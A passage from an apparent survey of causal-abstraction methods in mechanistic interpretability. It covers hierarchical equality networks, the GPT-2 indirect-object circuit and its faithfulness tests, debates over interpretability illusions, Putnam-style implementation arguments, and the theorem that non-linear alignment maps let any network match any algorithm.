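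This is the disjunction problem again, in a network whose weights are all known. Geiger, Harding and Icard make the same point with an imagined network that confuses one pair of unlike objects. The simple algorithm fits this network almost perfectly, but an algorithm with a built-in exception for that pair fits it perfectly. To call the confusion an error, one must prefer the simpler algorithm even though it is less accurate. Interventions alone provide no grounds for that preference. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest possible grounds, such as a larger system that corrects the network when it fails, or the likelihood that simple algorithms will be better for prediction.

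### A circuit without the middle step

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit, M*, that tests how far translation should go. It takes the same four inputs as the algorithm and has three other variables. D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D₂. No variable in M* compares only A₃ and A₄, and no other variable uses D₁.

Even so, D₁ and D₂ together reveal whether A₃ and A₄ are the same. If the first pair is the same, the second is the same exactly when the pairs match. If the first pair differs, the second is the same exactly when they do not match. In both cases, A₃ = A₄ whenever D₁ = D₂. One can therefore replace D₂ with a new variable:

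B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, otherwise 0

This change of variables is one-to-one, since D₁ and B₂ together determine D₂. It turns M* into the original algorithm. The new B₂ meets the three criteria because it carries the information, changing it changes the answer as the algorithm requires, and it can take the wrong value.

The problem is what counts as changing a variable. Suppose all four inputs are 1, so D₁, D₂ and C are all 1. According to the algorithm, setting B₁ to 0 should change the answer to 0. B₁ corresponds to D₁, but setting D₁ to 0 doesn't affect the answer, because nothing uses D₁. To carry out the translated intervention, the experimenter must also replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that gives 1 only when A₃ and A₄ differ. For this input, D₂ then becomes 0, and C copies it. The answer changes as predicted because the experimenter has changed D₂, which already held the answer.

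Many people would therefore deny that M* computes whether the second pair is the same. D₂ could be a table with sixteen rows, one for each input, and then nothing would compare A₃ and A₄. Geiger, Harding and Icard are still inclined to say that M* implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since an experimenter can use the translation to produce every effect that the algorithm predicts. They regard the resistance to this as an intuition about good explanation, because the algorithm may be a poor guide to what M* would do with new kinds of input.

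Their minimal sense of "use" is consistent, but it makes the use criterion too easy to satisfy. A direct reading of "use" should require something in the system to respond to the vehicle. In M*, the supposed vehicle for "the second pair is the same" is the agreement between D₁ and D₂, and no part of M* responds to whether they agree. In the network rotated by 20 degrees, by contrast, the output neuron adds both hidden values, so it responds to each rotated coordinate through its ordinary weights. Translations need some limit in any case. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that unrestricted translations would let every network implement every algorithm.

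### Chosen and tested mappings

A causal mapping also starts as a proposal. *Causal Abstraction* describes the labels on the hidden neurons as assigned by stipulation. Phillips assigned money to water in the same way, but no behaviour of the water could have shown that he was mistaken. By contrast, a single swap refuted the mapping of h₁ to the first input in the rotated network.

The interventions don't test what the inputs and outputs mean. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that these already have content. If 1 and 0 stand for smiling and frowning, then h₃ and h₄ represent whether two faces have the same expression. If they stand for up and down, the same neurons represent whether two arrows point the same way. Every intervention has the same result under both readings. The experiments support the claim that the neurons represent sameness, but whether they compare faces or arrows depends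 on how someone connected the network to its inputs.

In the trained network, the literal property consists of the values of eight rotated coordinates in the first hidden layer and the effect of swapping those values. The mapping labels each set of values "same" or "different" according to what the algorithm computes for the input that produced it. The mapping fails if two inputs produce the same values but need different labels, and it assigns no label to values that no input produces.

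The mapping depends on both the inputs that produce these values and the later layers that use them. The result of the final step depends only on whether the two comparisons agree, so swapping the labels "same" and "different" for both pairs would not change any prediction about the output. We can tell which label belongs to which values only by looking at the inputs that produce them. The mapping also depends on the researchers' choices, because they proposed the algorithm and allowed only rotations.

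If the swaps had failed to change the answer as predicted, that would have counted against the mapping, as it did against the assignments to whole neurons. One rival explanation is that the coordinates store the objects and not their relation. This failed when tested in the equality network, though a similar explanation succeeded in BERT. Another is that the coordinates represent sameness only for objects like those in the experiment. The network handled unfamiliar lists of numbers, so it had not just memorised a set of objects, but those lists came from the same random process as the ones in training.

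## The circuit that completes a sentence with the right name: when an intervention works for the wrong reason

The equality network had one task and a few dozen neurons. A language model does many things, so researchers who want to explain one of them must first find the parts involved. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification.

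The model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the repeated name, "John", from that of the right name. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, which means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Both figures ignore every other word the model could have predicted. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the right name is the model's top prediction, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

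### Twenty-six attention heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues searched for the heads that matter by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence, but replaced one head's output to a chosen later part of the model with its output for a sentence about three unrelated people. If the logit difference fell sharply, that connection mattered. This method, called path patching, led them to 26 heads in seven groups.

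On their account, the process starts at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route, with help from previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the next one. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") then carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, and backup name mover heads matter mainly when the ordinary name movers are missing.

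### Copying a name and representing it

"Copies a name" describes what a head does, and Wang and colleagues tested it directly. They took the activations at a name, applied a head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But copying a name doesn't require representing anything about it, so the test doesn't show that the head represents Mary as the indirect object, or as anything else.

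The S-inhibition heads could carry either the repeated name itself or its position. To test this, Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences in which only one of the two had changed. Both mattered, but position mattered more. They then did the same with the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing only the position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect. These earlier heads therefore seem to provide a pointer to a place in the sentence.

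With only two names, however, the position of the repeated name also fixes the position of the other one, so "the repeated name came second" and "the answer came first" are true of exactly the same test sentences. Sentences about three people, two of whom appear again in the second clause, would help separate these readings.

The task's name may also be misleading. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. Mary was still the indirect object, but the model now gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The circuit seems to track which name occurs only once, which in these sentences is usually the indirect object. Something else must help too, since the model still gave the right name the higher probability in most cases.

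### Three tests of a circuit

Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%.

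Completeness requires the two to stay close after further damage. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, each sufficient for the task. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, but deleting that mechanism leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still works. So for every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "without K". There are too many sets to check them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a search for damaging sets found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails this test.

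Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to make a difference, at least once some set K of other heads is gone:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

should be large for some K. Every head passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. Random deletions quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although it would be the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone.

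The faithfulness score also depends on how one removes, or ablates, the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices an experimenter has to make and find that no two of seven earlier studies made the same set of choices. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of particular connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads, which leaves in place connections that their diagram omits. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) replaced the outside heads' outputs with those from corrupted sentences instead of averages. The same circuit then scored 4.11 against the model's 3.55, or 116%, which can't be the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit explains. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation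 helps define the task the circuit has to perform.

The results also depend on the choice of sentences. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) largely confirms the roles of the heads, but finds subtle differences between sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method chose one circuit using ordinary two-person sentences and another using a variant with filler. On the ordinary sentences, the first circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.07 and the second had 0.33. Both scores are low, so they may reflect the method more than GPT-2.

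### Heads that take over after damage

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads now had the largest direct effects on the output. Four of these backup heads had closely resembled name movers before the removal, while others had attended to both names equally or to the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

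The word "backup" suggests that these heads switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler explanation, in which the compensating parts oppose the damaged part's signal all the time, and removing the signal removes the opposition. A single deletion can't distinguish the two explanations, so they varied the signal's strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They expected a downstream part's contribution E to follow a straight line:

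E(λ) = a + γλ

If a is 0 and γ is −1, the part contributes −1 in the undamaged model, 0 when the signal is gone and 1 when the signal is reversed. The contribution of a part that switched on after damage would instead stay constant and then jump. In four larger models, lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted a line, all seven with negative γ. So a head can compensate for damage without carrying any information that damage has occurred.

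### A patch that combines two unrelated directions

The position information could lie along a single direction, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tried to find it by patching. To patch a direction v of length 1 from a source sentence into a base sentence, one computes

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

which gives the base the source's reading along v and changes nothing at right angles to it. The patch can alter the output only if the reading differs between the two sentences and the direction affects later layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions.

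Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when the right name comes first in the sentence and −1 when it comes second, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every sentence, but if it were −1, the model would give the wrong name. The base sentence has activations (1, 0) and the source sentence has (−1, 0). Let v be the direction (0.71, 0.71). The base's projection onto v is 0.71 and the source's is −0.71. Patching replaces the first projection with the second, which adds −1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (−1, −1), to the base's activations. They become (0, −1), and the model gives the wrong name.

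| What the experimenter patches | New activations | Change in the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Diagonal (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) | +1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. Intervening along a direction at an angle α to the first neuron's changes the second neuron by 2 sin α cos α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that rewards large effects will therefore move towards an equal mixture of the two directions.

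Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The MLP of layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. (Layer and head numbers start at 0.) It has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the method used to find the rotation in the equality network, to learn one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured the percentage by which the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

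| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the second row covers what the three name movers can read. Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect disappeared when the unreadable part was removed. Copying all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the right answer, even though this also changes the value along the learned direction. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even larger effect. The effect therefore seems to depend on the MLP's position in the network rather than on anything it has learned.

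The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose output along it differed with the order of the names. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. (A value of 1 would mean that the two were the same.)

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

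Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. The logit difference can fall by about half with almost no practical effect, as when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the position signal, so a component that moves the model halfway is significant. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they searched each head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, yet a direction in the residual stream after that layer scored about 70%. They concluded that the information was spread over many heads, so a low score for one component can't show that it plays no part.

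Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the test, which keeps only the part of a direction that affects the output, also rejects good directions. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a network of three neurons, which turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third neuron carries x to the output, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. Wu and colleagues removed the part of this direction that the output ignores, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gave only 1.8, so by this test the third neuron would count as an illusion.

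This result depends on leaving the shortened vector at less than length 1. Makelov and colleagues' test patches along the line through the vector, which requires stretching it to length 1 first. The activations then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third neuron passes, but so does the suspect direction, an equal mixture of the first two neurons. This network's output depends on the activations along a single line, so every direction that affects the output has the same readable part. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though not for the reason they give. In GPT-2's MLP the readable part has up to 768 dimensions, so the test may be able to tell directions apart there.

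Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction isn't defective just because later layers ignore part of it. The suspect direction can even look like the normal one after a change of coordinates. In the two-neuron example, one could say that both diagonals carry the order of the names and that their effects cancel in every ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues admit that their evidence doesn't strictly rule out this description of the MLP, but they find it implausible because almost any MLP between two communicating parts of a circuit should contain such a pair of cancelling directions.

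The patch has a real effect, so "illusion" is a poor name for that effect. The mistake is to infer that the model normally uses this direction to carry the order of the names. The result for the whole MLP is evidence against that inference, although cancellation could also explain the result. The test with random weights is harder to answer, and Wu and colleagues don't discuss it. If a direction with the same effect exists in an MLP that has learned nothing, the effect is no reason to think that training gave the direction this function.

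### Newer tests

One remedy is to stop choosing subspaces for their large effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for subspaces whose activations are as independent of each other as possible. This search should avoid the two diagonals, because in every ordinary run the activation along one determines the activation along the other.

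Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can arise when one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the model doesn't connect them, even if neither direction is disconnected or dormant. They prove that if the inputs are well enough separated, some invertible linear map will link the two directions and pass the test of causal abstraction. In the language model Pythia-1b, they used such a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so this case is clearer than the MLP. It also weakens Wu and colleagues' defence, because the model may really use the gender direction, but for something else.

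Researchers could easily mistake Sutter and colleagues' second case for a discovery. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a learned map seemed to locate the step of carrying the one. Deleting the two dimensions involved reduced accuracy only to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, so Sutter and colleagues also moved the activations to many points in those two dimensions and recorded the output. The inputs separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

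Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a simpler check: compare the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching everything at the same place. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-neuron example, the diagonals' effects of −1 and +1 add up to 0. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction scored 140.7%, while patching everything there scored 123.6%, so by the same reasoning the remaining activations must push the output back by about 17 points. That excess is not evidence that the direction isolates the order of the names especially well. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of this kind of excess disappears when researchers search for a direction that reproduces the network's own effect instead of the largest possible effect.

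### The five questions for a head and a direction

Name mover head 9.9 and the learned direction in the MLP both change which name the model gives the higher probability, but the evidence for their mappings differs greatly.

| Question | Name mover head 9.9 | Learned direction in the MLP of layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the literal property? | Where it attends, what it adds to the residual stream, and how this changes the logits | Its reading for each sentence, and the change in the logits when someone patches it |
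| What is the mapping? | Its output stands for the name whose logit it raises most | One range of readings means that the right name came first, the other that it came second |
| What fixes it? | Training, the head's weights, and the final step that turns activations into logits | Mainly a search that rewarded a large effect |
| What would have shown it wrong? | A low rate of copying, or no change in the logits after path patching | A much weaker effect from its readable part, or no effect from the whole MLP; both occurred |
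| Which rival fits as well? | "Whatever token it attends to" | An accidental link between a direction that later layers ignore and one that is normally inactive |

The copying test used only names, so it can't show whether head 9.9 represents "name" or "token". Running it on words such as "store" and "drink" would help. "The right name" is a worse candidate, because the head copies "John" just as readily when it attends to "John". In Wu and colleagues' tests, the head's output alone was also never enough to change the model's answer, and reaching the best score took up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads.

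## Untrained networks that match an algorithm: why the mapping needs limits

When Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2's MLP random weights, they still found a direction that changed the predicted name. If a search succeeds in a network that has learned nothing, its success may come from the mapping rather than the network. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this worry in 1988, when he argued that, under a loose enough mapping, every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle similarly argued that the wall of a room runs WordStar, an early word processor.

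*Computation, Implementation, Cognition* explains that if Putnam is right, and running the right program is enough for having a mind, then a rock has a mind and a human brain has every possible mind at once.

### A rock that runs a program

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes Putnam's construction for a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B.

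1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from outside keeps changing it, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ cover all the states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ those in the second, and so on.
3. Define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. Map a to A and b to B. The rock now goes through ABABABA, as the machine does.

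The same method works for any other program that takes no input. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state, because nobody has an objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

Chalmers objects instead that a program specifies what would happen under other conditions as well as what does happen. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that isn't on the list, and the mapping would no longer apply. A program also has states that it doesn't visit on a given run, such as the one that displays an error message. The mapping must pair these with physical states that would lead to the right next states. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker claim, that every open system implements a single run of a program over a limited time. This claim doesn't threaten interpretability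 research, which uses interventions to find out what a network would do under other conditions.

But Chalmers also shows that Putnam's argument is easy to repair. Suppose an object has a clock, which steps reliably through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. This object implements every program without inputs, including the states that the program never visits. To implement a program with inputs, the object needs to give the right outputs and have a memory that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. For example, suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and another works out whether the number is prime but still answers 0. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second. The record determines which state the second machine would be in, so the prime calculation can be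 built into the mapping even though the first machine never performs it.

To address this, Chalmers divides the program's state into several variables and requires that each have its own physical part, and that the parts affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects meet these requirements for a complicated program. But applied strictly to neural networks, the requirement for separate parts would also rule out the rotation that revealed the two comparisons in the equality network, because rotated coordinates share the same neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore have to relax that requirement and decide how far.

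### Any network, any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel, 2025) considers what happens if researchers relax it completely. The paper uses alignment maps. An alignment map φ rewrites a layer's activations h as an equally long list of new coordinates, z = φ(h), and its inverse φ⁻¹ recovers the activations. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable of an algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned. Swaps work as they did with a rotation, which is one kind of alignment map. Other alignment maps can be nonlinear and can transform the activations in any reversible way.

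Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if a network meets five assumptions, then for any algorithm that solves the same task there is an alignment map under which every swap has the effect that the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs produce, which are the ones researchers normally use. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even if it never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
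2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.
3. For every possible answer, each layer has some setting of its activations that makes the network give that answer, with no tie.
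4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption gives the network an input memory like the one Chalmers described, and the proof uses it in a similar way. In the equality task with four values that are each 0 or 1, the sixteen possible inputs can be read as binary numbers, so that (1, 0, 1, 0) is 10 and (0, 0, 1, 1) is 3. If a layer has two neurons and different activations for each input, φ can turn the activations for input 10 into (10, 10), those for input 3 into (3, 3), and so on. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

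The map assigns the first coordinate to B₂, which records whether the second pair is the same, and leaves the other coordinate unassigned. With input 10 as the base and input 3 as the source, a swap gives (3, 10). No input produces two unequal coordinates, so the designer of the map can choose which activations (3, 10) stands for. The second pair is the same in input 3 and the first pair is different in input 10, so the algorithm's output after the swap is "no match". The designer therefore maps (3, 10) to unused activations for which the network also outputs "no match". If the designer does this for all 240 pairs of unequal coordinates, the network's output matches the algorithm's after every swap.

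The general proof repeats this step layer by layer. The designer never runs out of unused activations, because slightly changing the activations that produce a clear answer doesn't change it, so a whole region of activations gives the same answer.

In this example, the comparison of the two pairs happens entirely while the map is being constructed. The later layers only turn the chosen activations into an answer, which they could do for any algorithm.

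### Matches in networks with random weights

A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on examples not used in training. They used three kinds: maps that assign whole neurons to variables, linear maps (essentially rotations), and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks of various sizes.

They first repeated the experiment on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs matched the network much worse in the third hidden layer than in earlier ones, as in the original study. With large non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The original result is therefore evidence of where a rotation can isolate the comparisons, but may not show where the network stops encoding them.

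They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached high accuracy too.

For one algorithm, in which the proposed variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem also applies to it. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on them, but with the usual 1,280,000 its training accuracy never exceeded 55%. It could apparently memorise a small set of examples but could not learn the whole pattern. Geiger, Harding and Icard remark that reversible networks failed to learn the contrived maps in the proof. This fairly describes the results for the first-object algorithm, but reversible networks learned maps for the other algorithms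 without much trouble.

The results are more striking for language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The algorithm's single variable records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to Kristi") or ABBA ("Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to Juana"). Models of every size reached 100% accuracy on swaps before any training. The two smallest never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still match them to the algorithm after full training, though less accurately than when their weights were random.

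The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the first step to the last, so the score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only when training was complete. The results varied somewhat between training runs. In one of five further runs, the model never learned the task, and in another, the search found no good map.

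A network can score 100% on swaps between different sentences and still fail the task, because no map can change the result of swapping a sentence with itself. For this reason, the theorem needs its fifth assumption, and the experiments on untrained networks go beyond what it proves. An easy check is to report accuracy without a swap alongside accuracy with one.

### Should only linear maps count?

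The obvious limit is to allow only linear maps. Neurons compute weighted sums, so if a variable is encoded linearly, the next layer can read it in one step. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this restriction as a reasonable rule of thumb and list language-model studies in which linear methods located variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks.

Another experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports the restriction more directly, because they knew in advance which algorithm each network had been trained to use. The networks received three pairs of objects and had to say whether the middle pair matched and at least one other pair did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then whether either is true. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and, separately, whether the first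 or last pair does, then whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained one set of networks to use the first algorithm by performing swaps during training and rewarding the outputs that the algorithm predicts, and they trained another set to use the second algorithm in the same way.

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Non-linear map |
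|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" checks, then "or" | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| Middle pair, and "first or last" | about 100% | about 65% | perfect for both |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm, and non-linear maps could not. But the test favours linear maps, because the training forced each variable into its own group of neurons. The test shows that linear maps can recover a variable stored this way. It doesn't show how often ordinary training stores variables like that.

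Some networks encode information in a way that linear methods cannot read. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the direction of the activations encoded which symbol it was, and their order of magnitude encoded its position. Suppose the letter A adds 1 along its direction if it comes first, 0.1 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes third. The sequence ABA then gives a reading of 1.01. The third letter is A when the reading is 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 or 1.11, and some other letter when it is 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1. These values alternate along the line, so no single threshold separates them. Decoding the third letter requires removing the largest contribution first, then the next, which is why Csordás and colleagues compared the code to an onion.

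Another common counterexample comes from Engels and colleagues (2025), who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction can capture a circle, so this is evidence against the view that every concept has one direction. But linear maps can still handle it, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can assign the plane's two coordinates to a variable for the day. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such features multi-dimensional but still linear, and they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model realises a causal variable non-linearly. The Othello board seemed to need a non-linear code until someone found better labels, which is a reason for caution about calling a code either linear or non-linear.

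A linear map can also be too permissive. In later work on "parasite features", Sutter and colleagues made a subject's gender control the number of a verb, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also describe a simpler case, where someone adds a neuron that encodes gender to a working language model but doesn't connect it to anything. The model behaves exactly as before, but a linear map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls verb number and so pass the test.

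Researchers could restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that cannot increase the length of any activation vector. This prevents a map from amplifying a weak signal until it looks like an important variable. But rotations preserve length, so this condition would not exclude a rotation that mixes the gender neuron with the verb direction.

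*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that the definition itself doesn't settle where in the network each variable is, even if the network and the algorithm agree exactly under corresponding interventions. The hierarchical equality results illustrate this, since the non-linear mappings fit every layer equally well.

### Penalising complicated maps

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity, though it is unclear how large the penalty should be. Suppose a linear map scores 90% and an eight-layer map scores 100%. The network may store the variable in a complicated way that the linear map partly misses, or the eight-layer map may have learned part of the task itself. The scores fit both explanations, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity.

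Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare this to the older dispute about probes that learn a property themselves. Researchers tried subtracting a probe's score on random labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring the length of the shortest combined description of the probe and its errors. None of these methods won general acceptance. Sutter, Minder and colleagues noticed that the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the language model's own performance improved, while those of the largest maps were high throughout. They therefore lean towards linear maps, but admit that they can't formally justify this preference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, so even these maps may have learned some of it.

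Comparing trained and untrained networks may be better than looking for a fixed penalty on the map's complexity. Researchers can plot accuracy against complexity for a trained network and an untrained one of the same design. If the trained network needs a much simpler map to reach the same accuracy, training has made the variable easier to isolate. This conclusion doesn't require deciding how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, but it also doesn't identify the one correct map.

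### Does a match at least give control?

Geiger, Harding and Icard are less troubled by the theorem. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in the same minimal sense as the circuit M* does, because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to produce the effects that the algorithm predicts. They compare the theorem to results showing that any agent capable of certain behaviour must contain some internal model. Those results also leave open how the agent represents anything.

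The proof guarantees real control, but that control isn't very useful. In the example with sixteen inputs, an experimenter who wants to change B₂ has to look up the pair (3, 10) in a table of 240 entries that somebody filled in by running the algorithm. Anyone able to do that could overwrite the layer directly with activations that give the desired answer. All they need to know about the network is which activations lead to which outputs. A rotation is different because it has few adjustable numbers and the same rotation must work for every pair of inputs. When it succeeds on pairs that weren't used to find it, the network's own organisation has to account for much of the success.

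Control can also be useful without any claim about representation. If an engineer finds a change to the activations that reliably stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, it may not matter what the activations represent. But the engineer still needs to know whether the change will work on requests nobody has tried.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore propose to judge an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour beyond the cases used to find it. Researchers observe only a small sample of a network's behaviour. They often want to know how it will behave after more training, and few tasks have precise boundaries. Suppose a child can match pairs of shapes and faces, and somebody explains this by saying that the child uses the algorithm for hierarchical equality. The child should then also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails, whatever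 they used to compare faces does not represent sameness in general.

Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models, using only linear maps. One of their tasks was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers. An algorithm for this should not depend on the currency, so they could vary the question by switching to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that locating the algorithm's variables inside the model helped to predict its behavior on variants where other prediction methods could fail. The models tended to answer correctly when they used the existing algorithm to process the new question.

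Another experiment by Sutter, Minder and colleagues shows how much the choice of new cases matters. Their main test on name completion used new sentences with names from the training sentences. They repeated it with the 410-million-parameter model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set.

| Names in the test | Untrained model, non-linear map | Trained model, non-linear map | Trained model, linear map |
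|---|---|---|---|
| Also used to train the map | 100% | about 100% | close to 100% |
| New | no match found | 100% | reasonably high |

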